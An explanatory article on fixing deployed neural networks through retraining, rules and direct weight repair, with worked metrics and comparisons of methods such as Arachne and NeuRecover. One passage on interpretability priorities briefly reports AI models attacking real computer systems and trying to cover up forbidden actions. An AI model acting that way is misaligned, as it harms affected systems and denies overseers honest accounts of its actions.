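# Fixing Deployed Neural Networks by Retraining, and How Tests Guide It

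## How a deep network fails and what it means to fix it

Deep neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples. They sort photographs, detect malicious software, write text and steer cars, and all of them make errors in use. When an ordinary program gives a wrong result, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible and rewrite it. A deep network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. Engineers therefore tend to collect inputs on which the network failed, train it again and release a new version. They call this retraining, whether they start from scratch or continue from the current weights. Continuing from the current weights, usually in small steps, is called fine-tuning.

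### Weights and training

A network consists of layers of processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by the strength, or weight, of the connection that carried it, adds the products and passes on a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the early layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without anyone coding them by hand.

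LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits, is a small example. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it, among other networks, in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, a comparison of ways to choose test inputs. The network has 89,698 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its input is a picture, represented as a grid of brightness values, and its output is ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the highest probability is the network's answer. To train it, engineers need labelled examples, which are pictures paired with the correct digit.

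Training starts from more or less random weights and reduces a measure of error called the loss. For a task like this one the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

L(w) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, N for the number of training examples, xᵢ for the i-th picture and yᵢ for its label, and p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. With natural logarithms, a picture adds 0.105 to the sum if that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 if it is 0.1. The training algorithm takes a small batch of pictures, computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next batch. After many thousands of steps, the network gets most of the training pictures right.

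The network uses the same weights to classify all ten digits, and most of the difficulties of repair follow from this. A training step that improves the answer on one badly written 4 also slightly changes the outputs for other pictures. A picture that was close to the border between two digits may then be misclassified.

### Training, validation and held-out data

A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it will do on other data. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, recommends dividing the labelled data into three sets. Engineers use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare alternatives during development, such as larger or smaller training steps. At the end, they use the test set to double-check the version they have chosen.

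Engineers should not use the test set throughout, because each time they look at a score and change something in response, they fit their choices a little more closely to that set. Validation and test sets "wear out" with repeated use, as Google's lesson puts it, and the remedy is to collect fresh data. Copies of training examples in the test set do similar damage faster. The lesson describes a spam filter that reaches 99% precision on both training and test messages because many of the test messages were copies of training messages.

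Repair needs an additional dataset to supply the failures that the network will learn from. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) used 54,000 images of handwritten digits for training, 6,000 for validation, 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for the final test. The study kept the repair set separate because some earlier methods had taken their repair examples from validation or test data, which makes the results look better than they are. In the strict sense, held-out data are labelled inputs that engineers don't use for training or for any choice they make during repair. A set is no longer held out once someone adds its failures to the training data.

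Even untouched held-out data can mislead if conditions have changed since it was collected. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues define two forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, for instance because of blur or bad weather, but the right answer for any given input stays the same (P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not). In a label shift, the proportions of the classes change, as when malicious apps become more common, but each class looks the same as before (P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not). Google's lesson mentions a third possibility, that the right answers change over time.

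The effect varies greatly with the kind of shift. LeNet-5 scored 98.68% on ordinary test digits and 92.07% when half the test pictures were corrupted. When half were instead altered by an algorithm designed to cause errors, it scored 50.06%, so it got nearly every altered picture wrong. On a skewed mix of digits, it scored 98.97%, slightly better than on the ordinary digits. Zhang and colleagues also tested other networks, including a detector of malicious Android apps, whose score fell from 99.23% on apps from 2017 to 96.33% when half the test apps dated from 2018.

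### Mispredictions, faults and errors outside the weights

Suppose a post office sorts letters with a neural network that reads digits, and the network reads a 7 with a bar through the stem as a 2. This wrong output is a misprediction. If the training pictures contained hardly any barred sevens, the network will misread many others for the same reason, and this shared cause is the fault. Engineers have to infer the fault from the mispredictions they see.

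One way to infer a network's faults is to group its mispredictions by similarity and treat each group as a fault. Zhang and colleagues checked this on three groups in each of four datasets by retraining networks on 85% of the mispredictions in one group, then testing them on the remaining 15% and on the other groups. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points within the group used for retraining and by 21 points in the others. On classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the gains were 79 and 16 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each group represents a distinct fault. That seems slightly too strong, because retraining also corrected a fair number of mispredictions in the other groups, but in practice retraining on one kind of failure mostly repairs that kind.

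Some errors come from the software around a deployed network rather than from its weights. This software prepares the network's inputs, stores its past outputs and acts on its answers. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the surrounding product, all resolved by April 20. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". Retraining would have been the wrong fix, because the model was losing information it needed. The API, through which developers call the model directly, had shown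 no decline, which was a clue that the fault lay outside the model. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own evaluations had caught none of the three problems.

Both kinds of error can also occur in a single incident. After one of its driverless cars struck a utility pole, Waymo (2024) reported two remedies to the US road-safety regulator: a software update to improve the car's response to poles and similar objects, and a map correction that added a hard road edge between such objects and the drivable surface. The map correction changed the information available to the driving software without changing the weights.

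An error may have started somewhere other than where it is now, which makes it harder to diagnose. In *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025) divide development into nine stages, from stating requirements and collecting data to deployment and monitoring, and describe how a mistake at one stage spreads to later ones. For example, wrong labels enter before training and affect the weights the network learns. Correcting the labels doesn't change those weights, so the network must also be retrained. A bug in the code that runs alongside a finished network can be fixed by changing that code, without retraining.

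### The loop, step by step

At the imaginary post office, repair begins when staff notice misdirected letters and pass the pictures to the engineers. The engineers look for what the failures have in common, then build or extend a test suite, which is a set of inputs with expected outputs. The suite should include barred sevens in many people's handwriting, and ordinary digits too, in case the repair damages something that used to work. Thousands of new pictures arrive every day, far more than anyone can label, so the engineers select some of them, often using a score called a selection metric to rank the unlabelled inputs. People then label the selected pictures with the correct digits. The number they can label is called the labelling budget.

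The engineers then retrain the network on the new examples alone or on a mixture of new and old ones. They check the resulting version on validation data and, after choosing a candidate, test it on held-out data. If it passes, they release it and monitor it for failures, then repeat the process with the ones they find.

Waymo runs a largely automated version of this cycle. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how it starts with a program called the Critic, which flags poor driving in records of real trips. The company generates better alternatives for those events and trains the driving model on them. It then tests the new version in a simulator, where the Critic verifies the fixes, and releases it only after a separate safety process approves it. Machines also do much of the labelling. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*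 (2026) mentions automatic labellers that categorise the extracted data.

Automation on this scale eases the shortage of human labels. But Waymo derives the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model, so a blind spot common to all three could, in principle, go undetected at every step from flagging to verification. Feedback from riders and local communities, which Waymo also uses, is one source of failure reports that does not depend on that model.

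### Three uses for one test suite

Engineers want a test suite to reveal failures, estimate the network's accuracy, and supply good data for retraining. These aims conflict. A network that is right 97% of the time will mispredict about three of a hundred randomly chosen inputs, so a random suite gives a fair estimate of accuracy but reveals few failures. The same network might mispredict eighty of a hundred inputs chosen for their difficulty. That suite reveals far more failures, but anyone who mistook it for a random sample would estimate the network's accuracy at 20%.

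A test suite chosen to expose failures can be poor for both estimating accuracy and retraining. In Zhang and colleagues' classification tests, the selection metric that exposed the most mispredictions found about 105 in suites averaging 125 inputs. Its accuracy estimates were off by 73 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 points for random selection, and retraining on the inputs it selected slightly lowered accuracy. The networks were small and the suites never exceeded 200 inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems. But in a system of any size, a suite that favours failures will understate accuracy unless testers correct for how they selected the inputs.

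### Measuring a repair

Suppose the old version of a network gets 300 of 10,000 held-out inputs wrong. The new version corrects 40 of these errors but gets 25 inputs wrong that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old version right** | 9,675 | 25 |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 | 260 |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a version gets right. The new version gets 285 wrong, so accuracy rises from 97.00% to 97.15%. A significance test is needed to judge whether so small a gain is more than chance. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong inputs that the new version gets right, which is 40 out of 300, or 13.3%. Each of the 25 broken inputs is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is their share of all inputs, which is 25 out of 10,000, or 0.25%.

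The literature is not consistent about the denominators of these rates. You et al. describe the repair rate as a measure on the wrongly predicted inputs, but their printed formula divides by the whole test set, which would turn 13.3% into 0.4%. They must have meant the wrongly predicted inputs, because they report a repair rate above 70% for a network that was already 97.90% accurate, and no method could correct 70% of all inputs when only 2.1% were wrong. The negative flip rate, by contrast, divides by all inputs, including those that were already wrong, so 0.25% is slightly less than the chance that a previously correct input breaks, which is 25 in 9,700.

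The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of an update. The paper compares two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one network with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the test pictures without improving accuracy. A low negative flip rate doesn't prove that a repair is good either, since releasing the old version again would bring the rate to zero.

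Yan and colleagues also offer a relative rate, which adjusts for a more accurate network making fewer errors. It divides the negative flip rate by the old version's accuracy times the new version's error rate, which is the negative flip rate expected if the two versions made their errors independently. In the example, that product is 0.97 × 0.0285, or about 2.76%, and the relative rate is about 9%. The new version has broken far fewer inputs than an unrelated network of equal accuracy would have.

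A new error can do more harm to a network's users than an old one. You et al. give the example of doctors who have learned where to distrust a diagnostic system and may miss errors that an update introduces elsewhere. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same count to language models, measuring how many correct answers are lost when a model gains the option of declining to answer.

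These rates don't separate trivial errors from dangerous ones or show how many faults were fixed. The 40 corrections in the example might cover every input affected by one fault, such as all the barred sevens in the set, or they might be a few chance gains on each of a dozen faults. Engineers would have to look at the inputs to find out.

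## Why engineers retrain, and when they do not

The engineers at the imaginary post office know that their network misreads barred sevens. If the digit reader were a hand-coded program, they might find a line of code that treats any bar touching a slanting stroke as the foot of a 2, and add an exception for bars halfway up the stroke. LeNet-5 has no such line to correct, because it uses the same weights to read every picture.

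### Why one correction affects many answers

Engineers can calculate how to move the weights so as to correct one picture. Let m(x) be the margin on picture x, which is the network's score for the correct digit minus its highest score for any other digit. The network reads the picture correctly when the margin is positive. The gradient g(x) lists, for every weight, how fast the margin grows as that weight increases. To correct a misread seven, x₀, engineers could move the weights a small distance in the direction of g(x₀). The margin on any other picture x then changes by approximately

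Δm(x) ≈ η g(x) · g(x₀)

where η sets the size of the step and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the misread seven has a margin of −0.5 and the step raises it by 0.6, so the network now reads it correctly. Another barred seven has a similar gradient, so its margin rises by 0.5. An untidy 2 has a gradient that points partly the other way, so its margin falls by 0.2. If that margin was only 0.1 before the step, the network now misreads the 2. The overlap between gradients that lets one correction repair similar pictures also causes negative flips.

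The main technical argument for retraining is that it can correct failures while limiting damage to what the network already does well. When engineers train on barred sevens together with ordinary digits, worse predictions on the ordinary digits raise the loss, so the algorithm searches for weights that suit both. This does not protect performance on kinds of picture that are missing from the mixture. Weight repair, which changes a few chosen weights to correct given failures, has to limit the same side effects by other means.

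Changes to the system around a network can also have distant effects. Sculley and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) give an example in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, an interview study of machine-learning engineers: changing the default value of one input from 0 to −1 can drastically change how the whole system behaves. The edit looks trivial to a programmer, but a trained model may have learned to treat 0 as meaningful for that input.

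### How far engineers can read a network

If engineers knew what each neuron responds to, they might at least predict the side effects of a change. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, found early on that some neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In a well-known example, a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An engineer who weakened that neuron to reduce false detections of cats would risk making the network worse at recognising cars.

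The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons when a network has more concepts to represent than neurons. Two neurons can represent two concepts without interference if the concepts lie in perpendicular directions in the plane of the neurons' activations. A third concept can fit if the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Each concept then adds a negative amount to the readings for the other two, but many neurons replace negative results with zero, which removes it. The concepts interfere only when several of them occur together. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than neurons. If this explanation is right, knowing one concept that a neuron helps represent tells an engineer almost nothing about the others.

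Cammarata, who helped find the early examples, now rejects this explanation for them, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that InceptionV1 looked tangled because its architecture was flawed and the tools for studying it were weak. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026).

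Cammarata extends the argument to language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, about 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Many apparent mixtures of jobs turn out to be extensions of a single job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support part of the case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire. They conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond.

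Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two sets of figures are compatible to some extent, since labeling each neuron does not explain how millions of neurons together produce an answer. The dispute may also matter less for repair than it seems to. Cammarata reports that a network with less room uses coarser neurons, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car. Changing that neuron's weights to correct an error on vans could still break the network's answers on taxis.

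Interpretability teams at two large companies have meanwhile turned away from trying to understand whole networks. Anthropic's team had long concentrated on fully understanding its models' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, including cases in which they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering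 to work directly on practical problems.

These more modest methods can already help engineers find the cause of a fault. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, traced unprompted replies in Russian to malformed fine-tuning data. To remove such a fault at its source, engineers still have to correct the data and train the model again.

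### Examples as the specification

Even if engineers could fully read a network, they would still have to decide what should replace the faulty behaviour, and for most tasks they have no complete description of the correct behaviour. Nobody at the post office can define a handwritten 7 in a way that covers everyone's handwriting, so the working definition is a collection of pictures that people have labelled as sevens. When engineers add labelled pictures of barred sevens to the training data, they expand that definition, and retraining adjusts the weights to reflect the change.

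A definition made of examples has its own weaknesses. Several engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues found that the people labelling their data often disagreed, which gives the network contradictory examples. One, who worked in banking, warned that more labels do not help unless someone has decided what each label means. It can also be unclear when a network counts as faulty. In *Faulty or Ready?*, a study of how practitioners handle failures in image networks, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) point out that no network is completely accurate. A network's makers must choose a measure, a threshold and test data before they can call it faulty, and they can find little guidance on these choices in the research literature.

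Engineers can state some requirements exactly, however, and retraining then loses much of its advantage. For example, a shop's chatbot should give the opening hours listed in the shop's records, and a programmer can write that rule in a line or two.

### When the fault is in the code

The code that builds and trains a network can contain ordinary bugs, and retraining without fixing them would only reproduce the fault. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) note in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that a network can also behave wrongly when its code is free of bugs, because someone chose bad training settings or an unrepresentative training set.

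Humbatova and colleagues classified the faults that developers meet in practice. They read 1,059 documents from two websites where programmers publish code and answer each other's questions, and found 149 faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners yielded another 226 faults and added 27 of the 92 specific types in the final classification. The interviews probably added these types because programmers who ask for help online mostly describe problems in code, and trouble with data or training may never appear there. In a follow-up survey of 21 other developers, at least half had met each of 13 of the 15 fault categories they were asked about, and 24% had met the least familiar one.

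Some of the bugs in the study by Shankar and colleagues would have been hard to detect from a network's outputs. An engineer working on driverless cars recalled a change to a training script, meant to add altered copies of the training examples. The code swapped two variables, but training accuracy was still high. A colleague noticed the mistake while reading the code, and the engineer doubted that anyone would have found it otherwise. Another engineer found that the value the system used to fill in missing data had become corrupted.

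What engineers must do next depends on where the bug is:

| Fault | What engineers change | Train again? |
|---|---|---|
| Live inputs reach the network in the wrong format | Input code | No |
| The training script swaps two variables | Training script | Yes |
| The network has too few layers for its task | Architecture | Yes |
| Training examples carry wrong labels | Labels | Yes |

Only the first of these repairs, correcting the input code, leaves the weights unchanged. It helps if it makes live inputs match the training data again. If engineers prepared the training data with the same mistake, the network has learned to work with it, and correcting only the live inputs would create a mismatch. They would then have to correct both the training data and the live inputs, and retrain.

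### Retraining in practice

Shankar and colleagues give the fullest account of what engineers do after release. In 2021 and 2022 they interviewed 18 engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each. The engineers worked on driverless cars, chatbots, banking, advertising, computer security and other applications, at companies ranging from fewer than 100 employees to more than 1,000.

Most of the retraining the engineers described followed a schedule. The interval ranged from an hour to several months, and nobody reported a scientific method for choosing it. An engineer in financial technology called the choice "finger to the wind". One in computer security retrained every day because a single daily job was simple to run and kept the model no more than a day out of date. Another, who worked on recommendations, started a new training run whenever the previous one finished, and each run took three or four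 hours.

Scheduled retraining of this kind protects against distribution shift by adding the data that has arrived since the last run. It corrects a particular fault only if the new data contain enough correctly labelled examples of it. The post office could retrain every night and still misread barred sevens for years if nobody labelled any.

Late or missing labels often held engineers back. An engineer in finance waited at least two weeks to learn whether predictions had been right, and sometimes never found out. Someone at a small language-processing company spent two to three years building a system that let people label live data quickly. A marketing firm hired freelancers to label about 20 items a day. When engineers could choose what to improve, nine of the 18 recommended working on the data before changing the model. Most often, this meant giving the model new kinds of input.

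Ten of the engineers described ways of studying live failures and adding them to their validation data. The language-processing team just mentioned put every failed prediction into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected more examples like each failure and added them to the validation set. This protects later versions from repeating a known failure, but the network doesn't learn from the added examples, because engineers do not train on validation data. An engineer on driverless cars wanted each bug that a user reported to lead quickly to both a fix and better data.

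Many failures never reach the repair stage. Ten engineers kept a central list of bugs that was often too long to work through, so they had to set priorities. The engineer in computer security looked closely only at systematic mistakes that affected many customers. For a user with an unusual problem, which failures engineers choose to investigate may matter more than how they repair them.

Ten of the engineers released a retrained model in stages, usually between one and four, before it reached everyone. A new version might run on test machines first and then serve a growing share of customers, with an engineer checking the results before each step. In one team's closed trial area, staff pretended to be customers and insulted the chatbot to see whether it would swear back. Teams also compared versions on business measures, such as the share of visitors who subscribed, and held back a version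 that did not improve them. The whole process could take several months, but it tested repairs on inputs that nobody had thought to put in a test suite.

### Rules, filters and fallback models

Engineers who need a repair the same day often leave the model as it is and add a rule to the software around it. The language-processing company's model for picking out the names of people and other entities in text kept failing on the name of Egypt's president, which writers spell in many ways. The engineer responsible said that to retrain it properly, "We'd have to go through all the training data and then relabel it". The engineer instead added a simple rule that measured how similar a piece of text was to the president's name and treated a near match as the name.

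This was a sensible repair for one very prominent person. It took little work and could affect only text that resembled the name. In the terms of the post office example, though, it corrected a group of mispredictions but left the fault in place. If the model had trouble with variant spellings in general, it would still fail on other names, and each would need its own rule.

Other teams used rules to block outputs. A customer service chatbot sometimes suggested replies with opening times it could not have known, so engineers blocked any reply that mentioned a time. They found more filters to add by testing the chatbot before release and watching its suggestions in the early stages. Shankar and colleagues judge filters more effective here than retraining the model to give the right answer, because the aim was to keep the service running.

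Engineers add each filter to fix an urgent problem, and the filters tend to stay even though a later, better model may no longer need them. The engineer who worked on recommendations considered it too risky to remove filters already in use, since other parts of the system might have come to depend on them. Most of the systems in the study had become what Sculley and colleagues had earlier called "pipeline jungles", which are accumulations of models, data transformations and patches.

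Accumulated filters also complicate later retraining. Suppose the language-processing company eventually relabeled its data and trained a model that handled every spelling of the president's name. The old rule would still apply, and it might override the model when the text mentioned someone else with a similar name. Engineers who tested only the model would miss this error, and if they tested only the complete system, they could wrongly blame the model for it. They need to test the new version with and without the filters.

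Five of the engineers also kept older or simpler models to fall back on when the current one failed. The recommendations team would rather run a model that earned less money than have none running. A fallback gives engineers time to diagnose the failure, but it brings back whatever errors the newer version had corrected. Six engineers described giving each customer a separate model, so that one model's failure would not affect other customers.

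### What interviews can show about how common retraining is

The study cannot show that nearly everyone retrains, because Shankar and colleagues recruited people who were responsible for regular retraining. Engineers who maintain a model for years without changing it, or who repair it only with rules, had little chance of being included. The researchers stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes. That is a reasonable test of whether they had heard the main practices, but it gives little evidence of how widespread each one is. Ten engineers described staged release, but others may have used it without mentioning it, so ten is a minimum.

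The study also covers machine learning in general, and some of the models were not deep networks. A simple model that predicts clicks from a table of numbers may take minutes to retrain, so an hourly or daily timetable is weak evidence of how often large networks can be retrained. All the interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Balayn and colleagues studied deep networks for images, but only before release. They gave 18 practitioners, each with at least three years' experience, a hypothetical model and asked whether they would deploy it or try to correct its failures. The practitioners followed very different procedures and overlooked some kinds of failure. Most did not know the research literature on debugging networks, even though some of its methods could have helped them. This is one reason why repair tools from research see little use, whether or not the tools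 work. Watching people do a set task also reveals problems they miss, which is an advantage over asking them what they usually do.

The more recent *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 developers about the difficulties of testing networks that change from version to version, their own solutions and the help they would like. It adds to the evidence that repeated updating is normal in several industries. Like the other studies, it describes the practice but does not measure its share of all repairs.

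To measure that share, researchers would need repair records from a representative sample of companies, showing for each failure whether engineers retrained the model, changed the code, added a rule, went back to an older version or did nothing. Failures that nobody acted on would be the hardest to count, since they may leave no record.

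## Changing the weights directly, compared with retraining

Weight repair changes only a few of a network's weights, whereas retraining may change all of them and rules and filters change none. At the post office, engineers would look for the few weights in LeNet-5 that contribute most to misreading barred sevens as twos, and give those weights better values. If this worked, they would not need a long training run, and the network would still read other digits as before.

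The methods differ mainly in how they find the new weights. Some use trial and error, and others solve a set of constraints that the repaired network must satisfy. For language models, some methods use a formula to replace one stored fact with another.

### Searching for better values

In *Arachne*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) borrow an idea from the automatic repair of ordinary programs, where a tool finds suspicious lines of code, generates candidate patches and keeps those that pass the tests. Their method, also called Arachne, needs some inputs that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right.

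Arachne first chooses which weights to change by giving each one two scores. One is the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly the error depends on that weight. The other is forward impact, which measures how much the weight contributes to the network's output. Arachne computes both scores on the failed inputs and divides each by one plus the same score on correctly handled inputs, so a weight scores high if it matters a lot to the failed inputs and little to the correctly handled ones. It then keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. In three small image networks, this left between 8 and 14 weights on average.

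To find new values for these weights, Arachne uses differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them by recombination. Each of the 100 candidates is a list of new values. To challenge one candidate, the program picks three others and combines them:

v = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃)

Here F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The challenger v takes the candidate's place if it scores at least as well on this measure:

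fitness = Σ(correct inputs) score + α Σ(failed inputs) score

An input scores 1 if the patched network classifies it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if it doesn't, so making the network more confident about pictures it already classifies correctly doesn't raise the score. α sets the weight of a repaired failure relative to a preserved success, and its default value is 10.

Arachne did little when the errors were of many different kinds. Given a random tenth of a network's errors, it corrected between 8.7% and 13.0% of them, depending on the dataset. The paper gives two figures for the share of previously correct inputs that Arachne broke on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The figure is about 0.3% in the text but 3.1% in the results table. The larger figure must be right, because it means about 225 broken inputs against some 204 repaired across the whole test set, which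 is close to the small net loss that Sohn and colleagues report. With the smaller figure, the network would have improved substantially.

Arachne's results were much better when it targeted a single kind of error. The CIFAR-10 network often mistook cats for dogs, and Arachne corrected 83% of the examples it worked from and 71% of similar examples it had not seen. But a network can make this mistake less often just by labelling more images as cats, including images of dogs. With α at 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α at 1, both changes were small. Arachne had mostly moved the boundary between the two classes, which is worth doing only if one mistake is much more harmful than the other.

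Sohn and colleagues argue that this is sometimes the case, for example when a car's network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Their example of a fairness repair is less persuasive. In a network that classified faces by gender, Arachne reduced the error rate for women from 13.2% to 11.5%, but the rate for men more than doubled, to 5.6%. The gap narrowed mainly because the network got worse at classifying men.

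Sohn and colleagues also compared Arachne with Apricot, a method that trains extra copies of a network on parts of the training data and moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that answer correctly. Across five networks and three kinds of error in each, Arachne corrected 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted kind, and Apricot corrected 10.2%. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Arachne took two to seven minutes, while Apricot took between about two and ten hours, even though they had shortened its training. But Apricot sometimes raised overall accuracy where Arachne lowered it. They also tested retraining, which changed almost nothing, but they let it adjust only the few weights that Arachne had selected, so the result is little evidence about retraining as it is usually done.

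### A direct comparison with retraining

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, give a fairer comparison. Their method compares the final network with a version saved during its original training, one pass through the training data earlier, and finds inputs that only the earlier version got right. It then selects weights that changed a lot between the two versions and strongly affect the output on those inputs, leaving out weights that also matter for inputs on which the network improved. Finally, it uses a search to adjust the selected weights.

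Tokui and colleagues compared retraining with NeuRecover on nine combinations of network and image dataset. Retraining was clearly better when any corrected error counted. It corrected 12% to 46% of errors, compared with 6% to 18% for NeuRecover, and raised accuracy in all nine combinations. NeuRecover lowered accuracy in seven, although it introduced fewer new errors than retraining in six.

When the aim was to correct one kind of mistake, NeuRecover caused fewer new errors than retraining. In six such tests, networks repaired with NeuRecover got 0.2% to 2.0% of the inputs they had previously got right wrong, compared with 2.3% to 12.7% after retraining. For one CIFAR-10 network, this was about 40 inputs with NeuRecover and 400 with retraining. But retraining corrected 17.3% of the targeted errors on that network, compared with 4.6% for NeuRecover, and raised overall accuracy more.

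Some of the new errors after retraining may have arisen because Tokui and colleagues trained again from the initial state instead of continuing from the current weights. Two networks trained separately on the same data can disagree on many inputs even when they are equally accurate, so fine-tuning might have caused fewer new errors. The networks had also had only ten passes through the training data, so they were probably easier to improve by training than a finished product would be.

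The paper also reports that, in the worst case, Arachne made the network fail on almost 40% of the inputs it had handled correctly. That figure is for an early version, which Sohn, Kang and Yoo described in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The early version considered only the weights in the last layer and ignored correctly handled inputs when choosing which weights to change. The later version takes those inputs into account, so the figure doesn't apply to it.

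### Repairs with a guarantee

A search for new weights may fail to correct the input that prompted it. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) calculate a change to a chosen layer that is guaranteed to correct every input on a list, or prove that no change to that layer can.

Changing weights directly is difficult because each weight has two effects. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive results and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Changing a weight alters that function, but it can also switch neurons on or off, and then a different function applies. This makes finding exact solutions impractical for all but tiny networks.

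Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy, which they never change, determines which neurons are active. The second computes the output using that pattern of activity. If engineers now change one layer of the second copy, the output for any input x changes in direct proportion:

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

Δ is the list of changes to the weights, and J(x) gives the effect of each change on the output. Requiring the right class to score higher than every other class produces a set of linear inequalities. A standard linear programming solver can then find the smallest Δ that satisfies them all.

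Their small worked example shows why it helps to treat all the failures together, since repairing one alone can make another worse. A toy network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are −0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c. To meet the first requirement, a must be at least 0.6. Setting a = 0.6 alone would lower the second output to −1.9, so the changes b and c must raise it by at least 1.7. The solution with the smallest total change is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.13 and c = 0.

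The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur paired clear pictures of digits with foggy versions of the same pictures, and required the network to give the right answer at every level of fog in between. The pictures between each clear version and its foggy one form a line, which can be divided into a finite number of segments on which the network is linear. If the network is right at the ends of every segment, it is right along the whole line. For 100 lines, they had to check 16,024 points.

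### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured the effect on other inputs. They repaired SqueezeNet, an image network with 727,626 weights, on 752 photographs chosen because such networks often misclassify them. Its accuracy on these rose from 18.6% to 100%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the network until it classified all 752 correctly lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

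This advantage is partly due to how they chose the layer. They repaired each layer separately, then used the same ordinary photographs to pick the repair that lost the least accuracy and to report that loss, which makes the loss look smaller than it would on fresh photographs. The best repair took 8 minutes, compared with one to three hours for fine-tuning, but finding it by trying all ten layers in turn took more than four hours. For two layers, the program proved that no repair existed, and for another it ran out of time.

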